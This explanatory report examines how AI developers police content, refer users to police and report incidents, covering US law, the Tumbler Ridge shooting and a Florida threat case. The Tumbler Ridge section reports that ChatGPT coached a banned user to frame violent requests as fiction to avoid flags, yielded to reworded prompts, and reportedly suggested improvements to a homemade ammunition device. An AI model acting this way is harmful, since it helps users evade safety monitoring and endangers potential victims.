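# Accountability when private AI developers perform public safety functions

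## What AI developers do for public safety

AI developers such as OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs the chatbot Claude, perform many public safety functions, meaning tasks aimed at protecting people from serious harm that the state usually performs or supervises. They set rules on what users may say and do. They search conversations for signs of planned violence and pass some of those conversations to the police. They also report dangerous failures of their own systems, sometimes to an authority and sometimes only to the public. When a police department does such work, the law gives outsiders ways to examine it and object. AI developers do most of it under their own rules, and it is an open question who should hold them accountable and how.

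### Three functions

Most of the work by volume is content policing. Developers publish usage rules, run software that looks for violations, and ban people who commit them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, harassment, terrorism and weapons development among the uses the company may prohibit. It also describes the company's tools, which include blocklists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

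Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about one in ten. The total is not a count of dangerous people, because Anthropic also bans users for breaking its commercial terms or signing up from a region it does not serve, and it does not break the total down by reason. OpenAI has since added a milder sanction. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

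Threat detection is narrower and more serious. The company looks for users who may hurt someone and sometimes tells the police without being asked, a step known as proactive referral. OpenAI made more than 200 of these referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave almost no detail with the figure, omitting the countries and agencies involved, any arrests, and figures for earlier quarters.

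Developers also publish what they learn about organized misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months. One was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to Russia, against more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This is close to what a national cybersecurity agency does, but Anthropic picks the cases and decides for itself when it is "appropriate" to share intelligence with authorities.

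The remaining function is safety incident reporting, in which a developer notifies an authority about a dangerous event involving its own AI system. Suppose a model under test escapes its sandbox, the sealed environment in which engineers run it, and starts acting on real websites. The developer will probably know first, and may be the only one that ever knows. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, covers incident response and disclosure under its own heading, alongside containment and monitoring. Some US states have begun to require such reports by law. The developer has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to report, because reporting its own failure may invite a lawsuit, whereas banning a user loses it one customer at most.

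### The path of one flagged conversation

Of the three functions, threat detection involves the company most deeply in police work. For example, a user might tell a chatbot over several evenings that he is going to shoot a former colleague. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides what can happen next into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral, and later use by police and courts.

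During a conversation, the only decision is the user's choice of what to type, and nobody else outside the company can see the chat. The company keeps a copy, which may remain after the user deletes the chat. In a copyright suit by The New York Times, a federal court temporarily ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted (Suarez and Mieczkowski 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*).

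Software then flags the messages, using criteria and a level of sensitivity that the company has chosen beforehand. If the software is too sensitive, reviewers get too much crime fiction and angry venting to sort through, and if it isn't sensitive enough, it misses real plans. OpenAI's systems also look for patterns within long conversations and across separate ones, because a single message can seem harmless. People outside the company don't see the settings or the error rate.

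OpenAI's human reviewers weigh flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account, or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff score the risk against unpublished "structured criteria." Mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. Users who are banned find out and can appeal, but users who are cleared have no obvious way of learning that a reviewer read their messages.

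Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) and found that only OpenAI states that humans decide whether to refer. The others may well use human reviewers too, but they have not publicly committed to doing so.

The next step is referral, which depends on the referral threshold, the level and kind of risk at which a company decides to contact police. OpenAI's threshold is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which can be met even if the user never specifies a target, a weapon or a date. Anthropic's is considerably broader. It reserves the right to disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so will prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Google and xAI have only general clauses about sharing information, which don't mention police. Each company applies its policy alone,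 without prior review by a judge, and the police see what the company chooses to send. Cheon and colleagues found no published policy that promises to tell users after a referral, although five of the six companies have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data.

Public officials take over the decisions when information reaches police and courts. Officers choose whether to investigate, and prosecutors choose whether to charge. In October 2026, a Florida woman was facing a felony charge over messages to Claude that Anthropic had reported, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Investigators can also seek a warrant for further records. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT history, and another federal judge there has held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's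 chats with Claude.

Outsiders can see this last stage best because arrests and trials leave public records, but they see only the referrals that get that far. Even a defendant may have trouble reconstructing what happened. In a Brazilian case that Rijo recounts, police held a man for 54 days after OpenAI sent a tip that reached them through the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

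The published statistics are similarly more precise about government requests than about referrals that companies start. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. For the previous half-year, OpenAI also disclosed how it responded, and it had released data in one of ten emergency requests. For the referrals it starts itself, OpenAI has published only the figure "over 200". It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country or any error rates. Anthropic gives no count of the referrals it starts.

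### What US law permits and what it requires

The main federal statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents to others, with some exceptions. Under the exception most important for referrals, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), a provider may give a government body communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay.

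The statute says a company "may" report, so a company that reads a credible murder plan and does not report it has not broken the law. Neither has a company that reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Companies have the same discretion when police request data. Under the request policy it adopted in January, OpenAI (2026) releases data if it receives valid legal process or believes in good faith that there is such an emergency.

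Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports on to police, whether or not any child is in immediate danger. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. These figures are not directly comparable with 200 referrals in a quarter, because software can match a known image by its fingerprint, but there is no similar shortcut for deciding whether someone who writes threats about a colleague means them.

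It is unsettled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The Act applies to two kinds of business, "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services". In a study of how these definitions fit AI services, Pervaiz (2026) notes that they are about forty years old. One doubt is whether typing to a machine counts as communicating with anyone.

Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) argues that the Act plainly covers these models. Courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than 20 years, she argues, although only a computer answers in that case too. She adds that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that he may have just copied his usual template. Panelists in a discussion summarized by the law firm Perkins Coie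 also thought that many chatbots probably qualify. But Pfefferkorn was writing before courts had applied the Act's definitions to AI companies, and Cheon and colleagues deliberately leave the question open.

The emergency rule is an exception to a federal ban on disclosing users' conversations. If a court decided that the ban does not cover chatbots, federal communications law would no longer stop a company from sending police a conversation in which nobody was in danger. Only other laws and the company's own promises would restrict it, and those promises are loose. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to threats against others, but its privacy policy still allows sharing with governments to protect the company's rights or property, and OpenAI does not state which prevails.

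Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said it is unclear whether this protection covers chatbot conversations.

### Accountability, and what the police face

Accountability here means having to explain one's decisions to someone outside who can check them and impose consequences. It involves four questions: who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. If a city police officer arrests the wrong man over a supposed threat, the officer and the city may have to answer to a judge for the legality of the arrest, and the result may be a dropped case or an award of damages. If a company reviewer refers the wrong man to the police, the company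 would be the one to answer, but it is hard to say to whom. OpenAI's planned safety reports will disclose some of what the company would answer for, but their readers will have no power to check the figures or impose any sanction beyond bad publicity.

A US city police department works under several outside checks, and few of them carry over to an AI developer.

| Check | City police department | AI developer |
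|---|---|---|
| Records requests | Anyone can ask for documents under a public-records law, with listed exemptions | Does not apply; the company chooses what to publish |
| Constitutional limits | Officers need legal grounds for a search, and often a warrant | Limits police who demand chats; does not ordinarily limit a company that reads or volunteers them |
| Complaint bodies | Internal affairs units and, in many cities, a civilian review board | No outside body; users can appeal bans to the company itself |
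| Courts | Judges can exclude evidence and hear suits over rights violations | Partly; people can sue, but the liability rules are unsettled |
| Elected officials | Mayors and councils control budgets and usually the choice of chief | Partly; legislators can pass laws and hold hearings, but do not appoint or fund the reviewers |

The constitutional row is the easiest to misread, because the Supreme Court recently strengthened privacy in data that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held, six to three, that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained a suspect's phone location data from Google. It rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting a company hold their records. Suarez and Mieczkowski expect this reasoning to help users whose chat logs the government wants, but it does little for users whose chat logs a company sends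 to the government without being asked. The Constitution binds private bodies only when their conduct counts as the government's under the state action doctrine, and the conduct of a company acting on its own initiative usually doesn't.

The checks on police may not work well either. Heydari (2022) argues in *The Private Role in Public Safety* that public agencies have many of the faults that critics usually find in private involvement in criminal justice, namely weak democratic control, secrecy, weak legal accountability and bad financial incentives. In his view, private bodies sometimes do better, and whether a body is private is a poor guide to the harm it does. If he is right, an AI developer should be compared with a police department as it actually runs, with its slow records office and a complaint board that may have little power.

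People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy, and there are four main views. Some would let companies decide when to refer users to police, provided that they publish their rules and report how they apply them. Others want a legal duty to report, with legislators setting the referral threshold and penalizing companies that don't comply. A third group thinks that companies should not search chats for suspects at all, and that police should need a warrant to obtain a chat. A fourth would subject developers that do police work to the same records laws, constitutional limits and outside complaint bodies as police.

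## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida cases

Two cases show how companies have used the discretion US law gives them. In June 2025, OpenAI reviewed the account of a ChatGPT user who was writing about gun violence. It decided not to call the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened a sheriff's office in messages to Claude. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony.

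### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge account because its user had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. Some safety staff wanted to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the account did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, the referral threshold at the time. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, according to Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine that has investigated the case.

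OpenAI later said that it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy, and that an unnecessary police visit can distress a person and their family. But it had a recent reason to take such chats seriously. In late April 2025, after a fatal shooting at Florida State University, it had found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and had given that information to the police.

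After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and the company's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch her in time. A specialist in threat assessment, the work of judging whether someone is likely to turn violent, told Mother Jones that people often get around bans and keep using the service. An anonymous source in Canadian law enforcement speculated that OpenAI had cut ties to limit its corporate risk. Whatever the motive, when a company bans a worrying user without a police referral, it can no longer monitor them through that account, and the police remain unaware of its concerns.

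On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She injured about 25 other people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, two days after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found her second account and gave that to the police too. Most Canadians learned of the 2025 decision about ten days after the shooting, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. The RCMP then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them "after the incident," according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia,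 said that from the outside it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths.

### OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government

Four federal ministers met OpenAI on February 24 to discuss how to prevent another such attack. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said that, based on what they could see in June 2025, reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the threshold required.

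The newer threshold of "imminent and credible risk" sounds almost the same as the old one, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user does not have to have discussed the details of an attack. She added that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the revised criteria "if it were discovered today."

She was conceding that the same chats would have led to a call to the police under one version of the company's criteria but only to a ban under another. She did not concede that reviewers had misapplied the older version.

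Outsiders could not test her statement because they had seen neither the detailed criteria nor the chats. It is also unclear when OpenAI revised the criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked on them with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago," so at least part of the revision may have predated the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had re-examined accounts that the company had already banned.

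O'Leary also promised in the letter that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals would reach the right officers quickly. The company would improve its detection of banned users who return, periodically review the settings of its automated systems, and direct users in distress to local helplines. It would also work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria and on transparency about referrals. O'Leary set no deadlines and offered no outside audit. OpenAI's later count of referrals had no breakdown by country, so Canadians cannot tell how many went to their own police.

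That spring, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### What ChatGPT's replies contained

For seven months the public debate was mostly about the ban. On September 24, 2026, Mark Follman, an editor at Mother Jones, published the first report on what was in the chats, which turned attention to ChatGPT's part in them. He told CTV News that he had read "significant portions" of the history of both accounts (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

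According to Follman, the user opened the second account and told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged her and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again." ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got past the refusals by repeating a prompt or rewording it slightly. In one exchange, it complied with a request for a scenario about an attack on a college campus after she called it hypothetical. On the day of the shooting, her last exchanges were about the timing of past school shootings.

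In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted a ChatGPT reply that read "You can still be twisted." Another report that month described ChatGPT praising an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer and later suggesting improvements.

Readers could not verify much of this themselves. The Canadian Press noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) that Follman's September article did not describe its sources. The magazine's parent organization is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed. OpenAI declined to answer any of Follman's questions about his reporting, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If they had, OpenAI had another chance to call the police, closer to the attack; if they hadn't, its detection had failed with a user it already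 knew about.

Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the articles within days, saying that Parliament would address AI safety that fall (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

OpenAI gave its fullest answer in court. By late September it faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and another from the province (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). In December the company asked federal courts to dismiss the suits and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting). OpenAI also denied that its fall 2025 updates had made violent content easier to get, and said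 the user had complained about the newer versions.

The refusals complicate both sides' arguments. They suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, even if the user could get around them. But one person's prompts triggered those safeguards more than 1,800 times, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether that many refusals prompt a human to review the account. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence.

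The chats will help settle the argument over selective quotation. On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered their release on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues."

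Corley, a federal judge, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal some documents, so she did not settle whether the Act covers chatbots. It took almost ten months and a lawsuit to make the record public, after ministers had received a letter and a reporter had received no answers.

### Whether a referral would have prevented the killings

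Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved anyone. The strongest reason to think it might have is that the police already knew some of the user's history. They had gone to her home in 2023, after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and at one point they had confiscated guns from the home. She had also been involuntarily hospitalized. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) adds that she had apparently made a game on the platform Roblox that simulated a mass shooting at a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. OpenAI's reviewers probably knew little or none of this, but an officer who received the chats could have considered them together with the police file.

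Threat assessment teams exist to combine information in this way. People with mental health and police training work together to gather what family, teachers and officers each know before deciding how to intervene. Mother Jones reported that many past mass shootings followed a failure to share such information.

The same history also gives reasons to doubt that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with the user and had returned the confiscated guns, though the authorities said she used other weapons. A referral in June 2025 could have included only what was in the first account by then, and eight months is a long time for police to watch someone they have no grounds to arrest. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the magazine that police have often failed to respond properly to reports and that this kind of monitoring produces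 many false alarms.

Hindsight also makes it easy to judge the reviewers too harshly. In June 2025 this was one of the accounts that had been flagged, and OpenAI has never disclosed how many there were. Most of the people behind the others presumably never attacked anyone. A single missed case proves that the old threshold could fail, which OpenAI in effect accepted by changing it. But it doesn't show how often the old threshold failed, or how many harmless people OpenAI will report to the police under the looser one.

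### The messages that Anthropic reported

In the Florida case, Anthropic did alert law enforcement. The arrest report alleges that early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office right then. About twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers judged them serious enough to report. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and court records list a charge filed on September 30, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

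The woman is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). The court appointed a public defender and scheduled an arraignment, where a defendant enters a plea, for November 2. The press had reported no verdict by early December, and the accusations remain unproved.

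This was an easier case than Tumbler Ridge if judged only by the referral threshold. The messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's older, stricter test. They also fit two rules Anthropic has published: the broad clause in its privacy policy on preventing serious harm, and a narrower exception, in a support document on government requests, for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when Constantin wrote, so it is unclear which rule its reviewers applied. It is also unclear how they would have treated a vaguer message, which would be harder to judge against a threshold.

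Outsiders learned of the referral from the arrest report and the sheriff. The sheriff's office was both the alleged target and the agency that arrested the woman, and one of its intelligence detectives took over the investigation. Sheriff Carmine Marceno used the case to warn the public that "you are never truly anonymous." He also said the woman had told investigators she uses AI like a "diary."

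### Whether a message to a chatbot is a threat

Her remark about a diary matters legally because Florida's section 836.10 covers anyone who sends, posts or transmits a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." Other people can see a threat posted online, but someone who writes the same words in a notebook and puts it in a drawer has not sent them to anyone.

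Typing to Claude falls somewhere between the two. The words leave the user's device and travel to a company's computers, so a court may well find that she transmitted them. It is harder to identify the other person, because Claude is a computer program and she had apparently not shared the conversation with anyone. Wilkins reported that an Anthropic employee read the chat before the company told the police, so the company's reviewers may have been the only readers the statute could refer to.

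A prosecutor can argue that this is enough. The statute requires only that another person "may" view the threat, Anthropic's published policies warn that the company may share what users write, and a person did read it. The defense can answer that she was not addressing the reviewer, who saw the messages only because Anthropic's software flagged them. If that kind of reader counts, the statute could also cover angry notes saved in any online service whose staff can inspect files.

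Under the prosecutor's reading, a company's monitoring policy would, oddly, help determine whether its customer had committed a crime. If the user typed the same sentence into a model running entirely on their own laptop, no one else could read it. Business accounts would also be a difficult case. Mother Jones reported that their terms keep AI companies from looking at most chats, so another person would be much less likely to see the message.

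The woman's state of mind also raises a constitutional question. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars the state from punishing a threat unless the speaker was at least reckless, meaning they consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who sincerely believed nobody would read the words has a plausible defense. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic discloses its practices and that the Tumbler Ridge case had made chatbot monitoring national news. The court would then have to consider what she actually knew, and the public knows of the diary remark only through the sheriff.

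The case may end without an answer, since most criminal cases in the United States end in a plea agreement. A trial court's ruling would not bind other courts. A conviction would establish that she made a threat, but not that she would have carried it out, because the statute does not require prosecutors to prove that.

The verdict also would not show whether Anthropic was right to call the police. The federal emergency exception depends on whether a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger, whereas the Florida charge depends on what the user wrote and who could see it. A company could therefore be right to report a message that turns out not to be a crime, or report one that leads to a conviction although nobody was ever in danger.

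## The case for company judgment under published rules

In both of these cases a company decided alone whether to call the police. People who favor company judgment would leave that decision to companies, provided they publish their rules and report how they apply them. They can point out that a threshold written by legislators might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge either. US rules on when doctors and therapists may break confidentiality generally require an imminent threat, and OpenAI's reviewers looked for one and did not find it.

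### What a company can do that the police can't

A company can read much more than the message that triggered an alert. "I'm going to kill him" appears in thrillers, in complaints about a boss and in real plans, and often a reader can tell them apart only from the surrounding messages. OpenAI gives its reviewers that context because its software can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. A police officer who hears about one message from a worried friend lacks that context, but has the police file and can talk to the family. So the argument for company judgment depends on the company being good at deciding when to hand a case over, even if it is bad at investigating.

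Companies can also hire expertise and act on it quickly. OpenAI takes advice on its rules from psychologists, psychiatrists, and specialists in civil liberties and law enforcement. On October 30, about five weeks after Follman's first report on the Tumbler Ridge chats, the company announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. The change was to begin rolling out within weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). By contrast, courts still have to apply the Stored Communications Act's definitions from 1986.

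But a company that can change a rule in weeks can also change it without telling anyone. OpenAI had already broadened its referral criteria when it told the Canadian government about the change in February 2026, and it published the new wording for users on April 28.

Another advantage is that companies can get help to users without involving the police. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Cheon and colleagues found no later change to this policy. Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a trusted contact. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and any notice they send leaves out the chat itself. Meta has a similar scheme for the parents of teenagers and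 has chosen to alert them even when a teenager's meaning is unclear. One reason to keep the police out of such cases is that people who fear forced intervention may hide suicidal thoughts, even from clinicians.

Some supporters also worry that companies would overreact if the law punished every missed threat. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* predicts that providers that may be liable for any conversation later linked to a suicide will direct everyone to a crisis line or cut conversations off. Similarly, a company liable for missed threats of violence would protect itself by reporting every angry message. This is an argument by analogy, and a weaker penalty might not have that effect.

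### The "Between 988 and 911" framework

In the United States, people call 988 for the suicide and crisis lifeline and 911 for emergencies. *Between 988 and 911*, a 2026 report from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, covers conversations that fit neither number well. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the report starts from the fact that a chatbot company may see signs of planned violence before anyone has made a public threat. At that point, the police may know nothing, and the user may not clearly have broken any law.

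The Center separates what a company does with its users from what it reports to the government. The company would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police after human review. It would use its discretion when a conversation is worrying but not clearly illegal. For users in crisis, the Center suggests 988 as a possible source of support.

The law would mainly require covered providers to keep, publish and follow a violence escalation policy, which sets out how a case moves from the software to a reviewer and, if necessary, to the police. Providers would have to protect users' privacy, but they would have no duty to monitor conversations in general. Their accountability would depend on whether they carried out the policy in good faith.

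The biggest change would be the duty to follow the policy. At present, OpenAI can publish a referral rule and depart from it without breaking any law written to prevent that. Under the framework, departing from the rule would be a violation even if nobody got hurt. The good-faith standard would protect a company whose reviewer reads a chat carefully and gets it wrong, but presumably not one that publishes a good policy and assigns nobody to apply it.

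The framework might have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge. The Center's test requires a specific threat, while OpenAI's current threshold does not. As far as the public knows, the June 2025 account contained violent scenarios but no definite plan. It would probably have fallen into the discretionary category, and OpenAI could have banned the user, told nobody and still complied. The framework also imposes no duty to monitor. This spares users a law that makes companies read everyone's chats, but a company that looks for very little could follow its policy perfectly and miss nearly every threat.

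Legislators have already tried something similar for self-harm. Nearly a dozen states require operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for detecting suicidal talk and directing users to help, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. None of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, so companies still choose their own. State attorneys general generally enforce the laws, and individuals can also sue in a few states, including California and Washington.

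A California bill came closer to the Center's idea by including threats to other people. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, if a user made two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator would decide what to do under the operator's own policy and document the decision, and the operator would send the state an annual report.

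### Eight criteria for a justified referral

A duty to publish a policy is of little use if the policy is vague. Cheon and colleagues worked out what a good policy would contain, then compared that with what companies have written.

The researchers built on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her account, people share information in settings that have their own expectations, and passing it on violates their privacy if it breaks those expectations. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not her employer. People don't have settled expectations about chatbots yet, so the researchers chose a default rule that a company may use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use.

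One proposal sets out eight criteria for justifying a referral, based on a comparison of three sets of US rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal medical privacy rules (HIPAA), the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. The criteria have three levels of strength. Nothing can justify a referral that fails a required criterion. A company can justify one that fails a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. A referral that fails a recommended criterion may still be justified, but it protects the user less.

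| Criterion | What it involves | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | A risk of serious harm to someone's life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | A human reviews the case on the facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count | Required |
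| 5. Recipient | Police hear only about risks to others; self-harm goes to crisis support | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | The company states what kinds of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | The state separately controls use of the chat to punish the user for the chat itself | Recommended (for the state) |
| 8. Notice | Users can read the criteria and procedure in advance, and learn of a referral once the danger is over | Required in advance; recommended afterward |

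The three sets of rules explain much of this ranking. All three require serious harm, so the researchers made severity a required criterion. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so the researchers made that criterion presumptive. They used their own judgment for the rest. All three sets require some form of urgency, but the researchers made imminence only presumptive because an absolute rule would exclude a user who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't picked a day. None of the three requires human review, but the researchers did because software makes mistakes and a referral can lead to an arrest, which is hard to undo.

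They also applied the criteria to hypothetical cases. A company should refer a user who writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he already has, but not one who angrily writes "I want to kill them" with no sign of means or preparation. The user with the gun and no date falls under the narrow exception, so the company may refer him if a human confirms that he intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. When a user plans to harm his family and then himself, the company should tell the police about the danger to the family and address the user's risk to himself through crisis support.

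It is unclear whether the June 2025 Tumbler Ridge account would have qualified for that exception, which depends on concrete evidence of preparation.

A drawback of publishing the deciding facts is that users can then leave them out. ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on how to avoid another flag. Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish the kinds of facts that matter, such as a target or a weapon, and keep the workings of the detection software private. The published facts would still help a careful attacker a little, though probably no more than the published definition of a criminal threat does.

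### What six companies tell their users

In October 2026 the researchers collected the six companies' documents and compared them with the criteria. Three evaluators, who also wrote the study, each read every company's documents as a set. They left out the seventh criterion, which only the state can meet, and judged advance notice and later notice separately, which made eight points per company and 48 judgments in all. When the evaluators disagreed, the majority view prevailed.

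At first all three readers agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments. They then changed one rule of interpretation, redid the seven judgments it affected, and agreed on 41, or 85%. This figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because on some points no company had written anything, which is easy for three readers to agree on. On whether a company limits the information it sends, they all agreed for only three of the six companies.

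| Company | When it may share a conversation unasked | Who decides | What it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others (safety notice); also to protect rights, property and safety (privacy policy) | Trained reviewers | Personal data, including how someone uses the service |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property; also at its "sole discretion" | Not stated; needs a good-faith belief | Inputs, outputs and actions, among other things |
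| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated; the company must "believe" disclosure is necessary | "Limited information," which can include content |
| Meta | Seven situations, from emergencies to unauthorized use of its products | Not stated; needs a good-faith belief | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated; needs a good-faith belief | "Personal information" |
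| xAI | To protect anyone's personal safety, or the rights and property of the company and others | Not stated | User content, including chats |

OpenAI was the only company to state that humans decide, and the only one to limit its referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety. But none of the six companies has published the facts that decide a case, and none promises to tell users afterward or requires an identifiable target. Five of them leave open whether a conversation about self-harm could be referred to the police. Microsoft reserves the right to report crimes against itself, whether or not anyone is in physical danger. The table may overstate Microsoft's policy, because the relevant text covers the whole company and may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot.

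OpenAI's good result depends on the rule the evaluators changed, which determines whether its narrow safety notice or its broader privacy policy counts. In the first round, the evaluators treated the privacy policy's broad clause as the power the company had kept for itself, and on that reading no company limits referrals to imminent danger. They later gave priority to documents that deal specifically with referral, and the study reports both results.

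Companies may have decent reasons for vague wording. They can't list every danger in advance, and a narrow rule may miss a real attack. They also want room to avoid lawsuits. But OpenAI and Meta were specific about trusted contacts and parental alerts, stating which conversations count and that humans review them before any notice goes out. They could describe their police referrals with the same care. Cheon and colleagues also suggest that companies could easily resolve the conflict between documents by adding one sentence to each broad clause stating that unrequested referrals follow the safety notice.

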